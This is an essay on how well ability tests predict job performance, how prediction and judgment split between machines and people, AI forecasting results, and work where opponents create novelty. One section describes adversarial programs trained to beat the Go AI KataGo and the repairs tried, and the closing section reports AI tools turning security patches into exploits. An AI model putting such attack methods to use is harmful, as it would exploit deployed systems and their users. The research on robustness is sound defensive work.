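*Validity and utility of alternative predictors of job performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported a mean validity of 0.53 for ability tests in entry-level jobs, higher than that of any other predictor. The best-known figure, 0.51, comes from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which made up 62 percent of American jobs, though people often quote it as an average for all work. Hunter's average across all jobs was 0.45, according to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019).

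The 0.51 comes from American government studies of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, which also showed that validity rises with job complexity. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they remove the correction for range restriction using Hunter's average ratio of 0.67.

| Kind of job | Validity in Schmidt and Hunter | Variance explained | Validity without range correction | Variance explained |
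|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 | 34% | 0.43 | 19% |
| Complex technical | 0.56 | 31% | 0.41 | 17% |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 | 26% | 0.37 | 14% |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 | 16% | 0.28 | 8% |
| Unskilled | 0.23 | 5% | 0.16 | 2% |

Salgado and Moscoso later re-examined the original technical reports, which cover 1950 to 1985. They found that supervisors' ratings agreed more than Hunter had assumed, with a reliability of 0.70, and that range restriction was somewhat milder. Both findings make the corrections smaller. Their validities for job performance were 0.50, 0.44 and 0.32 for jobs of high, medium and low complexity, so validity still rose with complexity, though the estimates were lower overall.

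### The revision and the replies

In 2022, a team led by Paul Sackett made a much larger revision. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Some studies test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. But about 80 percent test people who already have the job, and employers rarely hired those people on the basis of the test in question, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores do. Earlier researchers had estimated range restriction from the first kind of study and applied that estimate to both kinds. Sackett and colleagues preferred to make no correction without a sound basis for one, and their estimate for ability tests fell to 0.31, close to the 0.32 in the example above before the second correction.

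More recent data give a still lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation between general mental ability and job performance of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. At the corrected value, general mental ability explains about 5 percent of the variance in performance, compared with 26 percent for Schmidt and Hunter's best-known figure.

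The practical difference is smaller than those percentages suggest. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output among skilled workers at 32 percent of average output. A worker who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should produce about 16 percent more than average if the test's validity is 0.51, 10 percent more if it is 0.31 and 7 percent more if it is 0.22.

Several psychologists rejected the revision. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) points out that the revision compares a corrected figure for medium-complexity jobs with an uncorrected one for jobs in general. He also argues that employers select for ability even without a test, by looking at education and interviewing applicants, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red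 herring*, Cucina and Hayes cite earlier research on clerical jobs, where studies of applicants and studies of employees gave nearly the same raw correlations, 0.23 and 0.21. That would be odd if range restriction were severe in one kind of study and mild in the other. But Cucina and Hayes doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, since people judge their own ability poorly, so the defenders of the correction don't agree on why it is needed. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) argued for the tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

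Cucina and Hayes's better argument is about how researchers measure performance. In older studies collected by Hunter, ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which an observer watches people do parts of the job. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the gap doesn't depend on that dispute. Sackett and colleagues respond that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, while everyday performance also depends on effort. The hands-on figure may be more relevant to automation, because a firm considering an AI system wants to know whether it can do the task, and ratings of human workers partly reflect diligence and helpfulness to colleagues.

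The revision does not remove the complexity gradient. Sackett and colleagues' estimate of 0.31 pools jobs of every complexity level, so it can't be used to test the gradient. But Hunter applied the same ratio at every level, as Salgado and Moscoso note, so his correction raised all the validities without changing their order, which is the same in both halves of the table.

The gradient may still be weaker now than it was. Cucina and Hayes find it paradoxical that validity has apparently fallen while jobs have become more complex, since the gradient implies that it should have risen. Sackett and colleagues report one suggested explanation, which is that manufacturing jobs dominated the old data and employers now also judge workers on teamwork and other things that depend less on ability. If so, reasoning might matter as much as ever for the tasks themselves but count for less in supervisors'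 ratings.

### Ability and job knowledge

High scorers might perform better because they reason better during the working day, or because they learned more about the job beforehand. Psychologists try to separate these explanations with path models, which divide a correlation into direct and indirect effects:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of ability on knowledge × effect of knowledge on performance)

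Suppose that one extra standard deviation of ability raises job knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and that one extra standard deviation of knowledge raises performance by 0.6. Ability then indirectly raises performance by 0.30 standard deviations through knowledge. Schmidt and Hunter, drawing on path models from the 1980s and 1990s, estimate that the direct effect is only about a fifth as large as the indirect one in ordinary jobs, which would be 0.06 in this example, and about half as large for supervisors.

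On these figures, about five-sixths of the advantage in ordinary jobs comes from knowing more. Supervisors seem to use more of their ability directly, perhaps because they get the problems that their staff can't solve. However, a path model can't prove the causal order it assumes. Written tests of job knowledge also partly measure general mental ability. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between the two. Some of that correlation may come from skill at taking tests, which would make the indirect effect through job knowledge look too large.

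Some evidence also suggests that ability matters beyond the period when people are learning a job. In data on about 10,000 people in 31 American military occupations, ability predicted performance about as well among experienced workers as among less experienced ones. If ability mattered only during learning, it should predict performance less well once the slower learners have caught up. Fast learners might simply stay ahead because there is always more to learn, but experienced workers may also keep using their ability on the job.

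General mental ability mixes fluid with crystallized ability, so we can't tell from these correlations how much fluid ability contributes. In 2011 the management researcher Bennett Postlethwaite compared the two directly, in a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies from the previous hundred years. Crystallized ability predicted grades, training success and job performance better than fluid ability did. The result for job performance also held when he looked only at jobs of medium complexity, but reasoning probably has its greatest direct effect in more complex jobs.

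Cucina and Hayes report a similar pattern among reasoning tests. The nonverbal tests are closest to Cattell's Culture Fair test, since they use shapes instead of words or numbers. The figures below include both corrections.

| Type of reasoning test | Training | Work simulations | Supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Verbal | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Quantitative | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

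Nonverbal reasoning is the weakest predictor in every column and explains only about 3 percent of the variance in supervisors' ratings. Its correlation with work simulations is much higher, at 0.43, but that figure is based on only five studies. Verbal and quantitative tests also require reasoning, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate fluid from crystallized ability. Verbal and quantitative tests may predict better partly because most jobs involve words and numbers, while few involve abstract shapes.

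These results fit Hebb's remark that a person may need intellectual power to find a good response but not to keep using it. A vocabulary score partly reflects how well somebody has learned over a lifetime, so fluid ability may have made much of its contribution years before the test. An employer can use the results without knowing this history, but someone planning to automate a job needs to know whether the knowledge is enough once it exists, and they can't fully determine that by comparing two test scores.

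### Older workers

Ageing is something like a natural experiment, because it changes fluid ability much more than crystallized ability. In the American test scores described earlier, fluid reasoning was about 0.4 standard deviations lower at ages 45 to 54 than at 20 to 24. If jobs depended heavily on fluid reasoning, job performance should fall with age.

Job performance barely declines with age. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Thomas Ng and Daniel Feldman found that age was largely unrelated to how well people did their core tasks, how creative they were, and how well they performed in training. Schmidt and Hunter list a correlation of −0.01 between age and job performance.

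This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the expected fall in performance is small. The highest figure for supervisors' ratings in the last table is 0.31, for quantitative reasoning. Even if that were entirely an effect of fluid ability, losing 0.4 standard deviations of fluid ability would lower performance by about 0.12 standard deviations. Spread over the roughly 28 years between those age groups, that would produce a correlation between age and performance of only about −0.05, which a modest gain in knowledge could completely offset.

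Accumulated knowledge is the most obvious possible explanation. In a 2012 review of the puzzle, the psychologist Timothy Salthouse suggested that people rely more on what they already know as they get older. He also noted that people seldom have to work at the limit of their ability, and that success depends on many things besides cognition. Time in a job is a poor measure of knowledge, though. An accountant who prepares the same simple returns for ten years may not learn much after the second year. Sackett and colleagues give years of experience a validity of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for tests of job knowledge.

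Selection could produce the same flat line. Workers who can no longer keep up may retire, lose their jobs or move to easier ones, so the 60-year-olds in a study are the ones who still do well. Some employers also make workers retire at a set age, normally 56 for American air traffic controllers. Workers' duties also change as they age. A senior accountant may pass the most unusual cases to a younger colleague and spend more time with clients, keeping the same job title and good ratings while solving fewer unfamiliar problems.

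These explanations have different implications for automation. If knowledge makes up for lost fluid ability, a machine with enough crystallized skill might do the work too. If older workers hand unfamiliar problems to others, somebody still has to solve them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people for decades, including those who leave their jobs, and record which problems they solve themselves. Even that study couldn't show how people would perform without fluid ability, because a 65-year-old accountant, for example, has lost some but still has plenty.

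### From differences between people to the needs of machines

Validity coefficients describe differences between workers, which can differ greatly from what the work requires. Driving a truck requires sight, but eyesight may hardly predict who drives best, because every licensed truck driver can see reasonably well. Similarly, if all the workers in a job had enough fluid intelligence, it could show no correlation with their performance even though the job required it every day.

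Conversely, reasoning ability can explain large differences in performance in a job that rarely requires reasoning. Suppose a hundred accountants have the workload described earlier, in which two of every 200 tax returns raise unfamiliar questions, and they do equally well on all the others. If reasoning ability determined who got those two right, it would explain all the differences in their performance, even though 99 percent of the returns didn't need it. A validity of 0.58 for professional jobs therefore doesn't mean that 58 percent of professional tasks require reasoning, or 34 percent (0.58 squared), or any other share.

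We also can't extrapolate from these correlations to a worker with no fluid ability. Test scores rank people against one another and have no true zero. Every worker in these studies could follow a new instruction, notice when something had gone wrong and work out a simple response, and supervisors probably took this for granted when they rated them. An AI system with weak fluid intelligence might know far more than any of these workers but lack abilities that they all share. Nobody in the data has that combination, so we can't use the correlations to predict how well such a system would work.

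Human workers also have to learn their jobs within a few years, from limited experience, and ability seems to matter most at this stage. Salgado and Moscoso's validities for success in training were 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55 for high-, medium- and low-complexity jobs. All three are higher than the matching figures for job performance and fall much less as jobs get simpler. Sackett and colleagues caution that nobody had yet re-examined the training figures for excessive range correction, although Cucina and Hayes cite a validity of 0.55 from a study of ten Navy schools that used a different correction. A machine can learn from far more examples than a person could ever see, so where those examples exist, it may not need the ability that helps people learn quickly.

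Ability tests may predict performance better in complex jobs only because those jobs take more learning. Nearly everyone soon learns all of a simple job, so ability makes little difference afterwards, whereas in a complex job there is much more to learn and able people learn more of it. If this is the whole explanation, broad training could automate complex jobs without fluid intelligence, though it would need more data for them. But the tests could equally predict better because complex jobs present more unfamiliar problems, as professionals' survey answers suggest. The larger direct effect of ability among supervisors gives some support to this second explanation.

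The essayist Freddie deBoer argues that the jobs that rely most on general ability may be the easiest to automate. He reasons that if the general factor in test scores reflects raw intellectual processing, it will lose economic value as people hand that processing to software, which has already happened in chess. He expects social, emotional and therapeutic skills to last longer, because tests don't capture them well and people want to be around other people. He makes an exception for a small elite, such as research physicists, whose creativity he thinks researchers have not yet captured. He calls this "100% informed speculation".

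Chess shows that a task can require reasoning from people without requiring general reasoning from a machine. A chess program can beat every human player by searching through positions and evaluating them, yet it can't solve any other problem. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and many jobs in which mental ability tests predict performance well have neither. A manager trying to work out why a good employee keeps missing deadlines can't search through positions. Schaal's exposure index nevertheless counts large differences between workers as a sign that a task is easier to automate. Schmidt and Hunter report that differences in output are largest in managerial and professional work, where the standard deviation is 48 percent of the average, compared with 19 percent in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs.

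DeBoer may be right that social skills matter to employers. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, measures of emotional intelligence predict job performance with validities of 0.22 to 0.30, about as well as ability tests do. This shows that supervisors value something that ability tests don't measure, but not that these skills will be hard to automate. DeBoer's timeline already looks too long for at least one occupation. He wrote that workers below the very top might need to worry in 50 or 100 years, and that "someday it's code that will write code", but AI agents already write code.

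## Prediction by machines and judgment by people

To make a decision, people need to estimate what is or will be true and know how much each possible outcome matters. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call the first prediction and the second judgment. They argue that recent AI makes prediction cheap, and they assume that judgment comes from people. If that assumption holds, people will keep an essential part of many jobs however well machines predict. But machines might also learn judgment from examples.

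### A decision with two unknowns

In the simplest version of the model, the world is in one of two states, which a prediction reveals, and the decision maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is worth the same in both states. In each state, the risky action is worth either more or less than the safe one, and the decision maker has to use judgment, which takes time, to find out which.

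Suppose a baker can rent a stall at a summer fair or stay at home and earn nothing extra. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. In either weather, the stall might make $100 or lose $200, and at first she thinks these two outcomes are equally likely. Rain, for instance, might keep visitors away or drive them under her awning. If she learns nothing more, renting the stall loses $50 on average, so she stays at home.

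A weather forecast alone doesn't help, because she still doesn't know whether the stall makes money in that weather. Judgment alone helps a little. If she works out the result for both kinds of weather, she rents only when the stall makes money in both, which has a one in four chance. If she has a forecast as well, she rents whenever the stall makes money in the weather she expects, which is half the time. Her average gains are:

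| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without a forecast | $0 | $25 |
| With a perfect forecast | $0 | $50 |

The forecast raises the value of judgment from $25 to $50, so cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable. With the forecast, the baker also takes the risk twice as often. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) likewise concludes that better prediction allows riskier decisions.

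The table leaves out the time that judgment takes. When Agrawal and colleagues include it, better prediction still raises the value of better judgment unless judgment is already quick. Someone who can quickly work out the payoffs in every state gains less from knowing which state to think about.

Real decisions have many more than two states. Suppose the fair could turn out in ten equally likely ways, a machine can recognize six of them in advance, and the baker stays home in the other four. Judgment is then worth 60 percent of $50, or $30. If the machine learns to recognize nine, judgment is worth $45. But if the number of states grows to 20 and the machine still recognizes only six, judgment is worth $15.

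Agrawal and colleagues speculate about which states this would leave to people. In the most common states, somebody already knows the best action, so a firm can program it. In the rarest, nobody can predict well enough to improve on a default action, which a machine can also apply. People would keep the states in between, which a machine can predict but which are too rare for anyone to have programmed a response.

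On this view, the most unfamiliar problems may be easy to automate, in the sense that a machine can always fall back on a default rule such as "decline the payment and ask the customer to call". Such a rule falls far short of solving the problem, though it may be good enough for a bank. No default rule would have put out the fire at the oil pumping station.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that a contract can't specify in advance an action that needs judgment, so they expect firms to assess such work more subjectively. Developers would presumably have the same trouble writing an automatic grader for it.

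### Declining a card payment

Card fraud is one of the paper's own examples, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs a bank $1,000 and declining a genuine one costs $50. If *p* is the probability of fraud, approving costs $1,000 × *p* on average and declining costs $50 × (1 − *p*). The bank should decline when

*p* > 50 ÷ (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%

A machine trained on past payments can estimate *p*, at least until fraudsters change their methods, but people have to judge the two costs. If a payment has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, approving it costs $100 on average and declining it costs $45, so the bank should decline it. But if wrongly declining the payment would cost $200 because the customer is abroad with no other card, the threshold for declining rises to 16.7 percent and the bank should approve it.

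Better prediction can also make judgment less valuable. If a machine predicts with 99.9 percent confidence that a payment is fraudulent, the bank should decline it whether a mistake costs $50 or $200. Banks should clearly approve genuine payments and stop fraudulent ones, so the exact costs matter only while the bank is unsure which kind it has. The baker, by contrast, doesn't know whether to rent the stall even when she is certain that it will rain. Better prediction therefore makes judgment more valuable where people don't know how to respond to the facts, and less valuable where the right response is obvious once they know them. Agrawal and colleagues similarly argue that better prediction was enough to automate driving in driverless cars because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation.

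Suppose that after an earthquake, a small charity's card, normally used for office supplies, is used to pay a foreign supplier for water purification tablets. The machine estimates a 10 percent chance of fraud, well above the usual threshold. But the bank's $50 estimate is for annoyed shoppers, and nobody there has estimated the harm of delaying clean water.

An employee reviewing this payment wouldn't need an exact figure for the cost of wrongly declining it. With a 10 percent chance of fraud, the bank should approve the payment if that cost is more than about $111 ($100 ÷ 0.9). A delay almost certainly costs more than that if the bank counts harm to others. The hard part is noticing that the $50 doesn't apply. A fraud detector trained only on payments would miss this, but a language model that has read about earthquakes might notice it, even with little fluid intelligence.

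### Judges and radiologists

Bail hearings are useful for comparing human and machine predictions because judges are supposed to base the decision, under New York law, on whether a defendant is likely to miss court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on a large set of New York City cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. They estimated that the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

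Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others with similar defendants. Among the people lenient judges had released, they identified those the model would have jailed to match the stricter judges' jailing rate. Because those people had gone free, the researchers could check whether they came back to court.

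Somebody still has to decide which of the two improvements is better, because the model can't determine how many missed court dates justify keeping a person in jail.

In radiology, a machine can estimate the chance that a mass is malignant, and a person judges whether that chance justifies a biopsy. Agrawal and colleagues recall that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Ten years later, hospitals still employ them, but people and machines don't always work well together. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and didn't account for the fact that the AI had used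 the same X-rays they had. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the paper recommends giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to both.

A Swedish breast-screening trial combined machine prediction and human judgment more successfully. An AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. In interim results from about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard screening.

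### Forecasting events that happen once

For bail hearings and mammograms, a machine can learn from many similar past cases. Questions in forecasting contests are often about events that happen only once, such as whether a particular government will fall by June. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI had never won the contest before.

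A separate Metaculus comparison ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, but bots took four of the top ten individual places, up from one the season before.

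Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it reports that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Its remark that Metaculus's professionals had been winning "by a large margin" no longer fits the 2026 results. However, it also notes that Metaculus's questions are short-term, so a tie there may not extend to forecasts about the next decade.

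These results are weak evidence about fluid intelligence. A question can be about a unique event and still be only a new case, because a forecaster can start from how often governments in similar trouble have fallen. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had suspected a year earlier that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, since they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He changed his mind after they solved open mathematics problems and began to reason through questions like skilled forecasters. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

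### Whether judgment stays human

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could supply judgment, because they saw no way for an AI to work out what people value beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That assumption now looks too strong, partly because much of what they call judgment is itself prediction. The bank's $50, for example, might come from a 5 percent chance that a wrongly declined customer closes an account worth $1,000, and that 5 percent is a prediction of what happens *if* the bank declines.

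In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but he lists conditional forecasts like this one among the remaining challenges. If AI learns to make these forecasts well, people would no longer need to work out the consequences of each action, only decide how much they care about those consequences.

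Machines can also learn how much people care about different mistakes by studying their decisions. If the bank's staff approve payments below a 4.8 percent chance of fraud and decline those above it, they are treating a missed fraud as 20 times as bad as a wrongly declined customer. A machine can apply the same ratio even if nobody wrote it down. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' own bail decisions, and following its predictions would have given better results than the judges achieved. The judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. Agrawal and colleagues themselves suggest that firms could study people's judgments and eventually program them into machines.

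This approach needs precedents, so it wouldn't have helped with the charity's payment, which was unlike any case people had decided. It copies people's mistakes as well as their values. If staff decline too many payments because they fear blame for missed fraud, the machine will learn to do the same. If people decide some cases only because those cases are rare, their role should shrink as more cases accumulate or as models get better at reasoning from few examples.

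Legal authority is another reason some judgments stay with people. Even if a machine could predict perfectly how a judge would weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of a missed court date, the law gives that decision to the judge. Better AI doesn't change this, though a new law could.

A hospital may also want a doctor to sign every discharge so that somebody is accountable for mistakes. Waiting for the signature can hold up work even if the doctor hardly needs to think, as can waiting for review of ordinary bug fixes.

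We could tell these reasons apart by watching whether a firm keeps a person after a machine's decisions consistently match theirs. If it doesn't, it probably needed the person only because precedents were scarce. If it does, authority or accountability is the more likely reason.

### Who loses work first

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, considers an AI that can do more than predict. It distinguishes routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, from "geniuses", who work out new answers. A paralegal applying precedent to an ordinary case is a routine worker, and a senior attorney developing a new legal theory is a genius. In the paper, a manager gives each question to one worker.

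The model places questions on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. If *d* is a question's distance from that answer, the value of each worker's response is

routine worker = 1 − *d*/*q*, or 0 if *d* is greater than *q*

human genius = 1 − *h* × *d*²

AI genius = 1 − *a* × *d*²

Here *q* is the distance at which routine workers become too uncertain to answer, and *h* and *a* measure how quickly questions get harder for human and AI geniuses as the questions become less familiar. The paper assumes that *a* is at least as large as *h*, so the AI is never better than a human genius. The table uses *q* = 0.25, *h* = 1 and *a* = 3.

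| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce. With these numbers, the manager gives them questions at distances slightly above 0.25, just beyond what routine workers can answer, because geniuses can still answer these easily. The most distant questions go unanswered.

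The paper then adds an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. At first, firms haven't reorganized, so routine workers keep their questions. The AI takes over moderately unfamiliar questions from the human geniuses, who move to the most unfamiliar ones, where their advantage over the AI is largest. Once firms reorganize, the AI also takes all the routine work if *a* is no more than 1/*q*², which is 16 in this example, and routine workers are left with no work.

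The condition is easy to meet. The paper assumes that *q* is below 0.5, so 1/*q*² is always above 4, and any AI with *a* below 4 can give a useful answer even to the most distant question. Such an AI would displace every routine worker in the model. This is partly because the paper treats AI as free to run and unlimited in supply, so AI answers a question even when its answer is only slightly better than a routine worker's.

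The AI in this paper has fluid intelligence by assumption, since it works out answers that existing knowledge doesn't supply. An AI with only crystallized skill would be more like an unlimited supply of routine workers. It would compete with paralegals from the start, and senior attorneys would keep the questions just beyond what it could answer. Routine workers are at risk in both cases, so fluid intelligence mainly affects what happens to experts.

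In Ide and Talamàs's model of a hierarchy, by contrast, people with little knowledge can gain from AI's help, and IESE Insight explains that people who know more than the AI are never redundant. The two models differ largely because a worker in a hierarchy can ask for help and then finish the job, whereas the manager in *Genius on Demand* gives the whole question to someone else. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be more valuable as a tool for workers than as a replacement, but leave that case to future research. An accountant who visits the bakery and asks an AI about an odd payment fits the hierarchy better, while a paralegal who only writes memos is closer to a routine worker in *Genius on Demand*.

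## Work in which opponents create the novelty

Some workers face unfamiliar problems because other people deliberately create them. Fraudsters look for payments that a bank's detector will pass, and hackers look for flaws that a security team has missed. In other work, the developer of an automated system can leave the rarest cases uncovered and hope they stay rare. But an opponent who studies the system will search for those cases and exploit them repeatedly.

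Suppose a machine checks a company's incoming invoices, and there are 100 equally common kinds of fake. The machine catches 99 kinds and always misses the other. Fraudsters who choose at random get 1 percent of their fakes through. A fraudster who tries one kind after another needs about 50 attempts on average to find the one that works, and after that every fake gets through. The machine is the same as before, but its success rate against this fraudster has gone from 99 percent to zero. In general,

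average failure rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

where *p* is how often each kind of case comes up and *f* is how often the machine fails on it. An opponent can choose the *p*'s, and will put all the weight on the kind with the highest *f*. Average accuracy then tells the company very little, and the worst case matters most. Better training coverage still helps, because if the machine missed only one kind in 1,000, the search would take about 500 attempts.

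### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The clearest experiments come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond to any position, but couldn't see its internal workings.

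The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end games too early. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple extra rule stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program. That adversary exposed a deeper weakness in KataGo, which badly misjudged whether certain large groups of stones were safe. Searching further ahead helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness.

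| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 (already well above human level) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until a move or so before its position collapsed. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

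KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that showed the weakness. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47 percent of games against the repaired program, which was examining 4,096 positions per move.

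Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

| Repair | Positions searched per move | Games a newly trained adversary won |
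|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but the defence didn't carry over to the next attack, even though people find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

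In the terms used earlier, these variants were new cases for a person but closer to a new kind of problem for KataGo. The difference in sample efficiency is large, since a novice can avoid the trick once someone explains it, while KataGo still fell for variants after a great many practice games on it. A current language model might do better than KataGo here because it can read an explanation, whereas KataGo could learn only from games.

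Agents in other games have shown similar weaknesses. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes an AI agent for competitive Pokémon that won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But a program trained to exploit the agent beat it about 100 percent of the time, and strong human players learned to beat it after enough games in a row. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, trained exploiters beat the agents from every competitive training method it tested, and people could beat the agents fairly consistently with simple strategies.

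In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks the wins in Wang and colleagues' experiments. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds. Other professionals had lost heavily to KataGo with the same two-stone advantage. Shin said beforehand that he would avoid fights and hold on to safe territory, and the deciding game went that way. He seems to have won through good ordinary play that suited the opponent and the handicap, without using the old blind spot. Three games are too few to show whether the same plan would keep working.

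### Traders, fraudsters and hackers

In financial markets a skill can lose value because other people learn it. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 signals that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the original data, returns from trading on these signals were 26 percent lower between the end of each study's data and its publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke, and attribute the further drop to investors who read the studies and made the same trades.

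So a trading program that never changed would have lost more than half, but not all, of its advantage. The remaining returns were higher in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where competitors have more trouble copying the strategy.

Fraudsters tend to change their methods when a defence improves. British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. According to the card industry's figures, annual losses from lost and stolen cards roughly halved between 2004 and 2008, from about £114 million to £54 million. Losses from purchases made online, by phone or by post, where chips don't help, more than doubled, from about £151 million to £328 million. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so not all of that increase came from fraudsters changing their methods.

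The security company Mandiant saw a similar shift in the break-ins it investigated in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that email phishing fell to 6 percent of intrusions as automated controls improved, while phishing by phone rose to 11 percent. Even a nearly perfect email filter could not stop the phone attacks, in which callers talked IT help desk staff into letting them past the login checks.

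In computer security, attackers have also become much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time from the release of a patch for a flaw to the first attack that uses the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, so in 2025 attacks began on average a week before the patch was released.

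CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which summarizes Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 breaches, reports that organizations are patching software flaws more slowly. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38 percent. Software flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of breaches with a known entry point.

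AI probably wasn't the main cause of those numbers. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures. But the later evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is making attacks cheaper:

- Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, before the public patch was available.
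- Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, describes an AI framework that Google discovered, which analyzes patches to work out how to attack computers that haven't installed them.
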